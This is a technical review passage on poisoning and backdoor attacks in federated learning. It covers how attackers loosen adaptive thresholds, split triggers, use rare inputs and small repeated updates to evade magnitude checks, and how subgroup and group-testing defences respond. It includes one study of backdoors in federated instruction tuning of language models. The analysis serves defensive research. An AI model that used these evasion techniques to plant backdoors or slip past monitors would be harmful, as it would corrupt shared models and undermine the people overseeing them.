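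*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) shows how much depends on that party. It simulated 1,200 genuine clients and 240 fake ones, whose updates worked towards the same end from round to round. In 29 of 45 tests, the resulting model performed about as badly as random guessing or worse, although the attacker knew nothing about the defence or the genuine clients' data. The attack aimed to ruin the model rather than insert a backdoor, but the same share of fake clients in a round of 999 would mean about 167 attackers, or six per subgroup.

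Authentication works well when someone already keeps a list of legitimate participants. In *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records*, Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar (2026) trained a model to predict deaths in hospital, using real patient records divided among ten simulated hospitals. An authority such as a licensing board issued each hospital a digital credential, and the system rejected updates from anyone without one. The researchers measured the model's accuracy by AUC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

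In one test, ten fake clients joined the ten hospitals and all sent the same random update. Taking the median of each parameter then gave an AUC of 0.50. With the credential check, the AUC was 0.87, the same as without an attack, even when 15 fake clients made up 60% of the participants. The system rejected all 15,785 updates that fake clients tried to register during training. On a local test network, the check added about 1% to training time.

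The credential check did not protect against hospitals with valid credentials. When the two largest hospitals trained on deliberately reversed labels, the average AUC fell to 0.41. Adding the median raised it to 0.89, because two of ten hospitals are a minority that the median can tolerate. So authentication can enforce a limit on the number of attackers, but another defence must deal with those who remain.

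This division of labour suits *SAFELearning*, but the credential system relies on a trusted issuer, and an attacker who deceives or corrupts that issuer can still obtain credentials. Millions of phones are also much harder to authenticate than hospitals, and one person can own several genuine phones.

### What masking partners can learn

Even authenticated attackers learn a little about their subgroups, because masking partners can recognise each other. If an attacker has eight partners in its subgroup (κ = 4), it recognises an average of 0.2 accomplices when 27 of 999 clients are attackers, 0.8 when 100 are, and 2.2 when 270 are.

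Each client must also know which six of its partners are in other subgroups, because it shortens only the masks it shares with those six. Two attackers who share a shortened mask can therefore tell that they are in different subgroups. Zhang and colleagues estimate the leak as the chance that all attackers in a subgroup form a chain of partners, which doesn't account for these links between subgroups.

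Their formula underestimates the probability for three attackers, and the error is much larger for more attackers. With ten attackers in a subgroup of 37, it gives a chance of a complete chain below one in a trillion, while counting the possible arrangements gives 2.8%. That is still low, and the chance of complete chains in all 27 subgroups at once is negligible. However, attackers may benefit from partial knowledge, since an attacker who recognises several accomplices has reason to think that its subgroup contains more than its share of attackers.

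Sharing information probably helps attackers little when there are few of them. If complete knowledge lets 27 attackers reduce the spread only from 0.48 to 0.38, knowing about a few partners cannot help them much. It could help more with around 100 attackers. Zhang and colleagues did not test attackers who used information from their partners.

### Loosening the threshold gradually

Attackers can also exploit the spread rule's dependence on earlier rounds. If they keep the spread slightly above normal without triggering an alarm, they raise the recent average and the threshold with it. With ρ = 1.2 and an average over ten rounds, a spread that always stayed at the limit would grow by about 3.4% per round and double in about 20 rounds. With ρ = 1.5, it would double in about nine. The attackers would have to be selected often enough to keep this up, which is much easier in a small consortium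 than among millions of phones.

Zhang and colleagues recognise this problem and offer two replies. They claim that even a continuous attack needs a minimum scale factor. They also argue that the spread falls as training converges, even when clients' data differ, so attackers who join late should make it jump suddenly compared with recent rounds.

The first reply is weak. It relies on the preliminary experiment discussed earlier and concerns the minimum update size needed to install a backdoor. That minimum does not apply to rounds in which the attackers only loosen the threshold, because they do not need to install a backdoor then.

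The second reply is stronger, because the spread among honest clients falls during training and keeps lowering the threshold, which attackers must work against. Zhang and colleagues also found that when five attackers took part from the first round, the server removed their contributions in all but the first few rounds, and the model later forgot the early backdoor. However, these attackers were trying to insert a backdoor, not to loosen the threshold slowly. Once the model has converged, the spread stops falling, so this protection is lost at the stage when backdoors last longest.

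Detection in later rounds also depends on which spread the server records after an alarm, which the algorithm does not specify. If it records the original value, one blocked attack with 14 times the normal spread would raise the ten-round average to 2.3 times normal, making the next attack harder to detect. If it records the value after replacing subgroups, a fully discarded round counts as zero. Two such rounds in ten would lower the threshold to 0.96 times the normal spread, and ordinary rounds would trigger alarms. A server could avoid both problems by leaving rounds with alarms out of the average.

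Studies in other fields have tested whether gradual changes can get past self-updating detectors, with mixed results. In tests on simulated robots, *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026) found that detection of gradual drift jumped from about 0% to about 100% once the drift exceeded a threshold rate. Within one family of detectors, that threshold varied from about 0.0003 to about 0.004, depending on the settings. *Can't Boil This Frog* (2020) found it impossible to retrain a detector gradually to accept larger attacks without triggering an alarm, either on the poisoned input or on a clean validation sample.

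*Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection* (2010) examined a network intrusion detector that kept learning from new traffic. The paper proved an upper limit on how far an attacker could shift the detector. The limit depends on the attacker's share of the traffic and the false alarm rate the operator will accept. The operator can therefore monitor false alarms on known clean data and stop updating the detector if they become too frequent.

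Both of these safeguards used data that the attacker had not influenced. *SAFELearning* has no such reference, since its threshold depends entirely on rounds in which attackers may have taken part. The nearest equivalent would be a fixed ceiling on the threshold, set during a trusted period. This is practical because the spread falls during training, so a ceiling that is right at one stage should not become too strict later, though it may become too loose.

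### Splitting a backdoor among attackers

The arithmetic above assumes that attackers are interchangeable, but they can also split the backdoor among themselves. In a *distributed backdoor attack*, each attacker trains its model on one piece of a trigger, such as one of four small bars in an image. The complete trigger then activates the backdoor in the global model. Many papers report that splitting the trigger makes backdoors stronger, longer-lasting and harder to detect.

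In *Splitting the Trigger or Adding Attackers?*, Lian, Zeng and Wang reviewed 19 studies of such attacks in November 2026 and found that none had tested this properly. The studies usually compared several attackers, each with one piece of the trigger, with a single attacker who had the complete trigger, so the split attack also had more attackers submitting more poisoned updates.

The researchers separated the two effects in 875 training runs. One group had a single attacker with the complete trigger, another had four attackers who each used the complete trigger, and a third had four attackers with one piece each. Everything else was the same, including the clients' data and the order in which the server selected them. In the main experiments, the server selected ten of 100 clients per round, attackers could take part over 200 rounds, and they did not enlarge their updates.

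Adding attackers increased the backdoor's success rate in every repetition of all 30 comparisons, by an average of 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points depending on the comparison. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers had a much smaller effect. When the researchers tuned both attacks equally, splitting the trigger changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

They also repeated the original distributed attack, in which attackers submit enlarged updates one after another. After 100 further rounds of honest training, the split backdoor was 8.5 points more successful than one inserted by a single attacker in one round, matching the advantage reported in the original work. But four attackers who all used the complete trigger did 22.8 points better than the single attacker, and a single attacker who submitted four times came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the advantage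 therefore comes from the number of poisoned updates.

Splitting the trigger by itself helped the attack when the pieces were far apart in the image, but not in the compact layout that most papers use. It also made models more responsive to single pieces. Models trained on separate pieces responded to the best single piece at a median of 86% of the rate for the complete trigger, compared with 19% for models trained on the complete trigger. A test that uses only the complete trigger can therefore miss part of the backdoor.

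Split attacks were no better at getting past defences that examine each update. Against three such defences on CIFAR-10, the complete-trigger backdoor worked 9% to 28% of the time and the split-trigger backdoor 3% to 9%. The experiments used only small visual patches in image classification, with five repetitions per setting, and did not test subgroup comparison.

Lian and colleagues discuss attacks in which colluding clients change their separate updates without changing the sum. They consider defences that examine totals to be less exposed to this strategy, but note that these remain largely untested against it. Assigning clients to subgroups at random offers some protection to a server that compares subgroups, because colluding clients usually end up in different subgroups and their updates are no longer summed in the same total.

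Their main result agrees with the arithmetic of subgroups. If attackers aim for the same shift, splitting the trigger does not change how their total contribution is distributed across subgroups, but adding attackers makes each contribution smaller and the distribution more even. A server operator should therefore worry more about how many attackers can take part than about how they divide the trigger.

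### Attackers with different goals

Attackers can share the work only if they want the same change to the model. The scale factor N/(ηa) contains *a* because every attacker contributes to the same δ. Two attackers who want different backdoors each need the full factor N/η for a one-round replacement. Their contributions also point in different directions, so they combine less efficiently. Attackers with different goals should therefore be easier to detect than the same number with a shared goal, at least when they enlarge their updates.

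Experiments confirm that rival attackers interfere with one another. *Act in Collusion* (2024) attributes this to malicious updates that point in substantially different directions when the attackers want different outputs. In *Infighting in the Dark*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested three independent attackers on CIFAR-10. With a standard attack, the average success rate was only 32%, and the gap between the most and least successful attackers was 88 percentage points, so one backdoor had almost entirely displaced the others. But they also showed that independent attackers can avoid this conflict, so a server cannot rely on it.

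*Non-Cooperative Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested up to eight independent attackers, each with its own trigger and target. When the eight took turns submitting one update enlarged a hundredfold, each backdoor worked almost perfectly at first, but its success rate had fallen close to zero by the next attacker's turn ten rounds later. When all eight took part continuously for 200 rounds without enlarging their updates, their backdoors worked on average 77% to 85% of the time on three datasets but failed on a fourth, which had many more classes.

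The attacks succeeded under unusually favourable conditions. The server used ten clients per round, so if all eight attackers were always among them, four-fifths of the updates were malicious. Capping each update's magnitude at 5 made almost no difference on two of the three datasets, and on CIFAR-10 the attacks' average success rate rose from 77% to 79%.

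## Can an attack succeed without a large update?

Comparing magnitudes works only if poisoned updates are large enough to stand out. Zhang and colleagues expect them to be large because training by honest clients counteracts a backdoor, so the effect of a small update soon disappears. This is reasonable when honest clients have data that contradict the backdoor. But an attacker can choose a backdoor that almost no honest client's data contradict, and small updates repeated over many rounds may then be enough.

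### Why rare inputs need less force

Honest clients' photographs of cars would counteract a backdoor that labels all cars as birds. If the backdoor affects only one airline's planes, and honest clients have no photographs of those planes, their training does very little to correct the mistake. *FAROS* (Hu, Hu et al., 2026) explains that normal updates are then less likely to make the model forget the backdoor.

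Suppose ten of 999 clients are attackers, each sends an update of magnitude 2 in the same direction, and η = 1. Together they move the global model by 0.02 per round. If honest training undoes a fixed share f of the accumulated shift in each round, the shift levels off at 0.02/f. Once the attack stops, half of the shift disappears in about 0.69/f rounds.

| Share undone per round | Largest possible shift | Rounds to reach a shift of 0.5 | Rounds until half has faded |
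|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.0 | 29 | 69 |
| 3% | 0.67 | 46 | 23 |
| 10% | 0.2 | never | 7 |

Real models do not forget as regularly as this, but the same weak resistance that lets small updates build up a backdoor also lets the backdoor persist after the attack ends.

There is also a theoretical argument that rare inputs need only a small change to the model. Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2020), in *Attack of the Tails*, start from *adversarial examples*, which are inputs that an attacker alters slightly to fool a finished model. Suppose that altering each of k rare inputs by at most ε would produce the attacker's chosen outputs. Wang and colleagues prove that a change to the weights of a single layer can then produce the same outputs on the unaltered inputs, without affecting the ordinary examples. The size of this change is at most

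ε√k/ρ

where ρ measures how distinct the examples look to that layer. (Formally, it is the smallest singular value of the matrix of the layer's activations.) With 100 rare inputs, ε = 0.05 and ρ = 1, the change has size 0.5 or less. A matching lower bound grows as the backdoor inputs come to resemble ordinary ones, which is why rare inputs suit the attacker.

The proof requires the layer to have at least as many units as there are ordinary and rare examples combined, and many real layers are much too small for that. It also shows only that a small backdoor exists. It would take experiments to find out whether one exists in smaller layers and whether a client could find it by training.

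### The first strong counterexample

Wang and colleagues called their attacks *edge-case backdoors*. The attacks use natural inputs that are very unlikely to appear in the training or test data. One attack aimed to make the model label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Others aimed to make it read sevens from old Swedish church records as ones, or classify positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

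The image task had 200 clients, of whom ten took part in each round. The word-prediction task had 80,000 clients and 100 per round. In the main tests of defences, an attacker took part in one of every ten rounds. Wang and colleagues found that the backdoors worked across their tasks when attackers made up 0.5–1% of all clients.

They compared three versions of the attack:

- The attacker only changed its training data and otherwise trained normally.
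- The attacker also kept its model close to the current global model.
- The attacker kept its model even closer, then enlarged the update, but only as far as the server's limit on magnitude allowed.

The second and third versions, when carefully tuned, got past every defence in the test, including a limit on magnitude, the geometric median and Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to their neighbours. So the attacker did not need to enlarge its update. Wang and colleagues show the success rates as curves over training, so it is hard to say exactly how much enlarging the update raised them.

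In the first version of the attack, the attacker controlled only the data. Training on the poisoned data usually produced a large update, and Krum and Multi-Krum blocked the attack in the image task. A rare-input backdoor therefore does not always produce a small update, and the update from an attacker who controls only the data may still stand out. But when the server only limited the magnitude of updates, the same attacker installed the backdoor gradually over several rounds.

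The experiments also confirm that the attack is weaker when honest clients hold some of the rare inputs with correct labels. This was true in all five tasks, though the attack was still relatively strong when honest clients held half of those inputs. Attacking less often slowed the backdoor down but did not stop it if training continued for long enough. The attack was less effective on smaller networks, but these were also somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs.

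The test of success was narrow, as in the earlier work on green cars. The test images of Southwest planes came from only 49 photographs, each used in four orientations.

### The same attacks with and without enlargement

Results from separate papers are hard to compare because their settings differ so much. The BackFed benchmark of Dao and colleagues tests several attacks under the same conditions. After the model has converged, attackers who control 10% of the clients have 300 rounds to attack, and then 300 rounds of honest training follow. Each round includes ten clients in the CIFAR-10 task and 30 in the handwriting task.

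The next table compares plain averaging with a server that scales down any update above a set magnitude. Each figure is the percentage of attempts in which the backdoor worked. In the first row, the attackers take part in only one round and enlarge their updates. In the other rows, they take part repeatedly without enlarging them.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, plain | CIFAR-10, limited | Handwriting, plain | Handwriting, limited |
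|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed patch, enlarged | 99.4 | 0.0 | 87.6 | 0.5 |
| Fixed patch | 58.2 | 48.9 | 65.2 | 66.9 |
| Rare inputs | 46.6 | 46.8 | 91.6 | 93.8 |
| A3FL (adaptive trigger) | 96.9 | 90.0 | 60.1 | 64.7 |
| IBA (generated trigger) | 100.0 | 100.0 | 97.6 | 98.0 |

Limiting the magnitude of updates eliminated the attack that used enlarged updates and hardly affected the others. This is strong evidence that repeated attacks do not depend on unusually large updates. A detector might still catch them, because an update of normal size can look unusual in other ways.

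The benchmark also shows that some claims about attacks were exaggerated. IBA's trigger fooled the clean model on up to 60% of CIFAR-10 test images before any poisoning, because it already worked as an adversarial example. Much of the attack's apparent success therefore required no change to the model. The original code for A3FL allowed pixel values that no real image could have, and the attack became significantly weaker when Dao and colleagues fixed this.

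How long a backdoor lasted depended heavily on the dataset. Under plain averaging, the rare-input backdoor stayed above 50% for 198 rounds after the attack in the handwriting task but barely reached 50% in the CIFAR-10 task. The fixed-patch backdoor lasted longer on CIFAR-10 (263 rounds) than on handwriting (48 rounds). A distributed backdoor attack reached only 38% on CIFAR-10 and failed completely on handwriting.

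Ten per cent of a 999-client round would be about 100 attackers, far more than *SAFELearning* is designed for.

### Fewer attackers and longer-lasting backdoors

*SPA* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a single attacker among 100 clients. The server picked ten clients at random each round, so the attacker took part only about ten times in 100 rounds. An ordinary attack that only mixed poisoned examples into the training data still worked 67% of the time on CIFAR-10, 71% on a similar dataset with 100 classes and 99% on traffic signs.

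The attack by Zhu and colleagues makes the model's inner layers represent images with the trigger like genuine examples of the target class. It worked more than 99% of the time on all three datasets. When they used three attackers and continued training after the attack, the backdoor's success rate stayed above 90% for more than 900 rounds. Most older attacks faded, typically within 100 to 200 rounds.

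These figures need the same caution as IBA's. The attacker chooses a trigger that already pushes the global model towards the target class, so some of the attack's success may not come from poisoning. That could also explain part of its persistence, because honest clients cannot remove a weakness the model had from the start.

Few of these papers report how large the poisoned updates were. *MARS* (Wan, Ning and colleagues, 2025) does so for an experiment with 20 clients, four of which used 3DFed, an attack that checks whether the server has accepted its earlier updates and adapts. The poisoned updates could be smaller than honest ones, as in the *Coward* experiment of Li and colleagues. The directions of the poisoned updates in *MARS* did not stand out either. Their cosine similarity to honest updates was about −0.08, which is within the range for pairs of honest updates (at least −0.54 to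 0.77).

*Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) examines language models that clients jointly train to follow instructions. When 2% of the examples at each affected client were poisoned, the backdoor worked more than 70% of the time. The number of rounds it needed to reach full strength fell almost linearly as the number of affected clients grew. No one has to manipulate an update in this scenario, because clients can unknowingly train on poisoned examples from untrusted data.

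*STAIN-FL* (2026) tested attackers who took part only occasionally in training a surveillance system. In the most persistent case, the backdoor's success rate had not settled below 20% after 919 rounds of honest training. Success rates above 40% faded quickly, however, so only a weak backdoor lasted. The paper judges stealth by the loss of ordinary accuracy, which averaged 1.0–1.7 percentage points but does not show how large the updates were.

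*Structure-Aware Distributed Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2026) notes that attackers who split a trigger to make each update less conspicuous often have to poison more data or continue the attack for longer.

### The traces that small updates leave

A server can still detect small updates when it can inspect each one separately. In the tests of Zhu and colleagues, Multi-Krum reduced the ordinary attack's success rate on CIFAR-10 from 67% to 0.4%, and FLAME, which looks for updates with unusual directions, reduced it to 0.3%, but neither had any effect on *SPA*.

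In BackFed, Dao and colleagues used Multi-Krum as a detector and gave it the number of attackers. On CIFAR-10, it identified 83% of the poisoned updates in both the fixed-patch and the rare-input attacks. When updates are nearly at right angles, the squared distance between two of them is roughly the sum of their squared magnitudes, so a distance-based test such as Multi-Krum mostly rejects large updates. This suggests that the poisoned updates were larger than most honest ones, even without being deliberately enlarged.

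On the handwriting task, by contrast, Multi-Krum found 26% of the poisoned updates in the fixed-patch attack and only 2% in the rare-input attack. Picking clients at random would have found about 10%. The rare-input updates were evidently closer to the others than many honest updates were, and the rare-input backdoor also worked best on this task.

*Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025) presents FeRA, a defence that runs 64 sample images through each client's model and measures how the internal activations differ from those of the global model. Along the five main directions of variation, these differences varied 68% less for backdoored models than for honest ones, probably because a reliable backdoor has to produce the same response every time. Models from attackers who enlarged their updates showed unusually large variation instead.

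FeRA therefore has one check for unusual consistency and another for inflated variation. Obioma and colleagues tested them on two attacks, with these results:

| Checks in use | Neurotoxin | Anticipate |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 95.2% | 93.7% |
| Consistency only | 1.7% | 95.5% |
| Consistency and inflation | 1.4% | 1.8% |

Neurotoxin concentrates on parameters that honest clients rarely change, and the inflation check added almost nothing against it. Anticipate accounts for the honest updates that will follow, which makes its updates more varied, and only the inflation check stopped it. Some modern attacks therefore still produce abnormally large updates, but a server cannot rely on every attack doing so.

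FeRA also became less reliable when clients' data were extremely uneven, and the average success rate of eight backdoors rose from 1.7% to 7.6%. *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (2026) makes a related argument for using several checks at once. If an attacker hides one sign of an attack while keeping the backdoor effective, other traces can appear, for instance in the pattern of updates over time.

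These findings show that a backdoor can be detected even when the malicious update is small. But the methods all examine each client's model or update, which secure aggregation hides. A server that compares subgroups has to find the same traces in the subgroup averages.

### What averaging does to a small update

One attacker's update of magnitude s contributes only s/n to the average of a subgroup of n clients, or 0.11 when s = 4 and n = 37.

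Averaging also reduces honest variation, though not by as much. If honest updates have magnitude m and are all at right angles to one another and to the attacker's, replacing one honest update with the poisoned one multiplies the squared magnitude of the average by

1 + (r² − 1)/n, where r = s/m

An attacker who matches the honest magnitude (r = 1) does not change this quantity. Sending twice the honest magnitude lengthens a 37-client average by 4%, and sending half shortens it by 1%, so looking for suspiciously small averages would not help either.

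Whether the server can notice such changes depends on how much honest magnitudes vary. Suppose again that their squares have a standard deviation equal to their mean. For a single client, the attacker then changes the squared magnitude by r² − 1 standard deviations. For a subgroup average, the change is (r² − 1)/√n standard deviations, because averaging divides the attacker's effect by n but the standard deviation by only √n. With 37 clients in the subgroup, the subgroup test is therefore about six times less sensitive by this measure.

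If the server raises an alarm at three standard deviations, a test of single clients catches updates more than twice the typical honest magnitude, while a subgroup test catches only those more than about 4.4 times that magnitude. The gap is slightly smaller in practice because averages produce fewer extreme values, so the server could use a lower threshold for the same false-alarm rate. Partial parameter disclosure widens the gap because it gives the server only coarse information about each subgroup's total.

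One advantage of averaging is that it can expose coordinated attackers whose individual updates have ordinary magnitude. If k attackers in the same subgroup of n clients send identical updates, their contributions add up while the honest ones largely cancel. The squared magnitude of the average is then 1 + (k² − k)/n times its normal value. Two attackers lengthen a 37-client average by only 3%, but four lengthen it by 15% and seven by 46%. Testing each client's magnitude separately would miss them all. Comparing subgroups could therefore be the better magnitude test against a large group of coordinated attackers, as long as chance spreads them unevenly across the subgroups.

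### Which attacks the comparison can catch

The number of rounds available to the attackers makes a large difference. In the table's example, ten of the 999 clients are attackers, the clients are split into 27 subgroups, the target shift has magnitude 0.5, honest updates have magnitude 2, and η = 1. We assume that the backdoor affects inputs so rare that honest training doesn't undo any of the shift. The last column is for a subgroup with one attacker.

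| Rounds used | Magnitude of each attacker's update | Relative to an honest update | Change in the subgroup average's length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 25 times | 4.2 times as long |
| 5 | 10 | 5 times | 28% longer |
| 10 | 5 | 2.5 times | 7% longer |
| 25 | 2 | equal | none |

Honest averages vary by about 8% under the same assumptions, so the comparison should catch the one-round attack easily and the five-round attack most of the time. It would probably miss the ten-round attack, and it has nothing to detect in the last attack.

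A subgroup test is well suited to detecting model replacement by a few clients and short attacks by clients that the server seldom selects. It should also work when honest clients' data strongly contradict the backdoor, because attackers must then send large updates to offset the honest ones. It is unlikely to catch attackers who return often with updates of normal size, or clients who train in good faith on poisoned data. It cannot detect triggers that already work on a clean model.

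The experiments behind this conclusion used between 10 and 100 clients per round, and none tested *SAFELearning*. An attacker among ten clients supplies 10% of the average whenever the server selects it, whereas ten attackers among 999 supply 1% in every round. Over 100 rounds the total contribution is about the same, but honest clients have more opportunity to correct small, steady changes than a few large ones. Small attacks may therefore be less effective in very large rounds than these success rates suggest.

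Lowering the threshold would catch smaller attacks but also exclude more honest clients with unusual data, as in the oilfield simulation. Wang and colleagues gave ten honest clients correctly labelled photographs of Southwest planes, which could have corrected the backdoor, and found that Krum never selected any of those clients.

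## What else can be tested on a subgroup aggregate?

The magnitude rule reduces each subgroup's average to one number, its distance from the global model. A server that can read the whole average can run other tests. In *Meta-FL*, the server compares the averages with one another parameter by parameter. In *FedGT*, it applies each average to the global model and checks how well the result classifies images. In both designs the server reads exact subgroup aggregates, whereas in *SAFELearning* it reads only their high-order bits.

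### Applying robust rules to subgroup averages

In *Meta-FL*, the design of Aramoon and colleagues, the server combines the averages of several random subgroups with a rule that researchers originally designed for single updates. The paper tests six rules, including these four:

- *Krum* adds up the squared distances from each average to its nearest neighbours and keeps only the average with the smallest total. If the server expects up to f poisoned averages out of G, it counts the G − f − 2 nearest neighbours. The rule's guarantee requires G to be at least 2f + 3.
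- The *coordinate-wise median* takes the middle value of each parameter.
- The *trimmed mean* drops the highest and lowest values of each parameter, here 20% at each end, and averages the rest.
- *Norm bounding* shortens every average that exceeds a set magnitude, then takes the mean. Aramoon and colleagues set the limit at the magnitude of the smallest average in the round, so all averages ended up the same length.

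Suppose five subgroup averages have the values 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.3 and 6.0 for one parameter, and the last is poisoned. The plain mean is 2.06, the median is 1.1 and the trimmed mean is 1.13. Krum with f = 1 compares each value with its two nearest neighbours and picks 1.0, because 0.9 and 1.1 are both 0.1 away. Norm bounding cuts the 6.0 to 0.9, which looks just as good here. But with many parameters, it shortens the poisoned average without changing its direction.

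### Tests on traffic signs and house numbers

Aramoon and colleagues divided photographs of 43 types of traffic sign among 150 clients and photographs of house numbers among 300, in both cases moderately unevenly. The backdoor was meant to make the model read an 80 speed limit as 50, or a 6 as a 1, when a white square appeared in the corner of the picture. Some attackers sent ordinary backdoored updates, while others multiplied theirs by the number of clients in the subgroup so that one attacker could dominate the average.

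For every rule, fewer attacks succeeded when the server applied it to subgroup averages rather than single updates. Krum improved the most. Aramoon and colleagues attribute this to the lower variance of averages.

Norm bounding remained weak, especially against enlarged updates. The geometric median and a variant of norm bounding that adds random noise also remained weak. Honest clients have no pictures with the white square, so their updates do not counteract the backdoor. The norm limit also applied to whole subgroups, and a single attacker could dominate a subgroup's average.

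The comparison favoured *Meta-FL* because it used ten or fifteen times as many clients per round as the baseline. The researchers tried to give the server the same number of items to compare in both designs, but an item is one client's update in the baseline and a whole subgroup's average in *Meta-FL*. The main text describes 15 subgroups of five clients against a baseline of five clients, and the appendix describes 15 subgroups of ten against a baseline of 15.

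The researchers also kept the number of poisoned items equal. Krum can tolerate at most six poisoned items out of 15. To reach that limit, 40% of the baseline's clients would have to be attackers. With 15 subgroups of ten, six attackers in different subgroups would be enough to reach it, which is 4% of the clients.

The enlarged attack was weaker in *Meta-FL* as well. In the baseline, multiplying an update by the number of clients is enough to replace the model fully under plain averaging at η = 1. With 15 subgroups, multiplying by the size of one subgroup gives only a fifteenth of the factor needed. A fairer test would give both designs the same clients and attackers. Subgroups would then reduce the variation among honest items but increase the share of poisoned ones, a trade-off that Karimireddy and colleagues analysed for small buckets.

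The paper's test of ordinary accuracy did use equal numbers of clients, and *Meta-FL* produced more accurate models with every rule. This is plausible, and Krum is again a useful example. When Krum is applied to single updates, it keeps only one client's update in each round, but when it is applied to subgroup averages, it keeps the combined updates of several clients.

### Larger subgroups

Aramoon and colleagues then kept 15 subgroups and increased their size from 5 clients to 10 and then 15. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean all became more robust, especially when there were many attackers who took part often. But the number of poisoned subgroups stayed fixed as the subgroups grew, so the attackers' share of all clients fell by two-thirds.

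If the proportion of clients that are attackers stays fixed instead, larger subgroups are more likely to contain an attacker. The table assumes that 4% of clients are attackers and that the server assigns clients to subgroups at random.

| Clients per subgroup | Chance that a subgroup is clean | Expected poisoned subgroups out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 82% | 2.8 |
| 10 | 66% | 5.0 |
| 15 | 54% | 6.9 |

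At 15 clients per subgroup, the expected number exceeds Krum's limit of six. The experiment therefore supports using larger subgroups only when a server can recruit more clients without recruiting more attackers.

*CQSA* proposes similar comparisons for secure aggregation that uses entangled quantum states and random clusters of four or five clients. The server would compare cluster sums by distance and by angle, using Krum, the median or a trusted reference update. *CQSA* argues that this should work because the quantum encoding multiplies every parameter by the same constant, which preserves angles and relative distances. This removes one possible obstacle but does not show that a poisoned cluster stands out after averaging. The simulations measured the quality of the quantum states and did not include poisoning.

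### Finding individuals with overlapping groups

*FedGT*, by Xhemrishi and colleagues, identifies individual attackers by adapting *group testing*, a method for finding a few infected people in a large population by testing pooled samples. A negative result clears everyone in the pool, and overlapping pools help narrow down who caused a positive result.

An *assignment matrix* records which clients belong to which groups, with 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Xhemrishi and colleagues illustrate it with five clients in two groups. Two tests have only four possible outcomes, too few to distinguish five clients, but a third group solves this for a single attacker:

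| | Client 1 | Client 2 | Client 3 | Client 4 | Client 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose groups 1 and 3 test positive and group 2 tests negative. The negative result clears clients 2, 3 and 5. Client 1 must then be malicious, because everyone else in group 3 has been cleared. Client 4's status remains uncertain, because client 1 alone could explain the positive result in group 1. If all three groups test positive, the attackers could be client 2 alone, clients 1 and 3 together, or some other combination.

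Real tests also make mistakes, so the server works with probabilities. *FedGT* assumes that each test is wrong 5% of the time. If client 1 were the only attacker, the pattern above would then have a probability of 86%. If client 2 were the only attacker, the probability would be 4.5%, because the test of group 2 would have to be wrong. The server combines these probabilities over all possible sets of attackers to calculate how likely each client is to be malicious.

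Xhemrishi and colleagues offer two ways to decide which clients to flag based on these likelihoods. The *threshold version* flags every client that looks suspicious enough. The *counting version* estimates the number of attackers from how many groups tested negative, then flags that many clients, starting with the most suspicious. The server then removes the flagged clients and returns to ordinary secure aggregation with the rest.

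### Testing whether a group is poisoned

The server keeps a validation set of 100 labelled examples and measures how accurately each group's combined model classifies them. If the attackers want one class mislabelled, the server identifies that class by checking whether accuracy on any one class differs between groups, then measures accuracy on that class only.

The server also calculates the *first principal component* of each group's final-layer weights, which is the group's position along the direction in which the groups differ most. Xhemrishi and colleagues observed that groups with the same number of attackers tend to have similar positions.

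Each group is now a point with two coordinates, accuracy and position. A standard clustering algorithm sorts the points into clusters, and two statistical scores determine how many. The server treats the groups in the cluster with the highest average accuracy as clean and all other groups as poisoned.

Unlike Krum, which relies on the majority, this test doesn't need most groups to be clean, because validation data can show which cluster is good even if it contains a single group. In the main experiments, 15 clients formed eight groups of four. With five attackers, each group has only a 15% chance of being clean, so on average about 1.2 of the eight are. If no group is clean, the method can fail badly, since eight positive results lead the server to flag every client. Xhemrishi and colleagues chose a matrix that keeps the chance of having no clean group at or below 20% with five attackers.

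The test is coarse, however. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so 100 random images include about ten of each, and accuracy on one class moves in steps of about ten percentage points. The test also works only if the poisoning affects how the model handles ordinary examples. Attackers who mislabel horses make a model worse at recognising normal pictures of horses, but a backdoor triggered by a white square, or one that affects only a single airline's planes, can leave validation accuracy unchanged. *FedGT*'s experiments used mislabelled classes, so they do not show whether it can detect the backdoors that *Meta-FL* and *SAFELearning* were built to stop.

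### Results on photographs and skin lesions

In the CIFAR-10 experiment, attackers labelled horses as deer. Clients trained for 30 rounds, and the server ran the group test only once, in round five. In the skin lesion experiment, attackers labelled melanomas as harmless moles. The researchers divided the skin lesion images by the imaging system that produced them, which made the clients' data very uneven.

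Xhemrishi and colleagues report these results for five attackers among the 15 clients. "Attack" is the percentage of horses labelled as deer, or of melanomas labelled as moles. "Accuracy" covers all classes, and for skin lesions it gives each class equal weight.

| Defence | CIFAR-10 attack | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Skin-lesion attack | Skin-lesion accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.4 | 78.1 | 38.7 | 60.3 |
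| Geometric median | 25.2 | 79.7 | 38.5 | 61.7 |
| *FedGT*, counting | 18.6 | 79.5 | 22.7 | 61.4 |
| *FedGT*, threshold | 5.3 | 76.5 | 17.7 | 54.9 |
| Ideal server | 3.7 | 80.5 | 20.0 | 61.0 |

The ideal server is given the attackers' identities and removes exactly those clients. On CIFAR-10, the threshold version stopped the attack nearly as well. Even without attackers, the model labelled 4.1% of horses as deer, so a rate of 5.3% is nearly as low as possible.

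The threshold version reduced overall accuracy by 1.6 percentage points compared with no defence, because it also removed honest clients. When only one group has no attackers, its negative result clears four honest clients but leaves six others mixed with the five attackers. The counting version removed fewer honest clients but missed more attackers.

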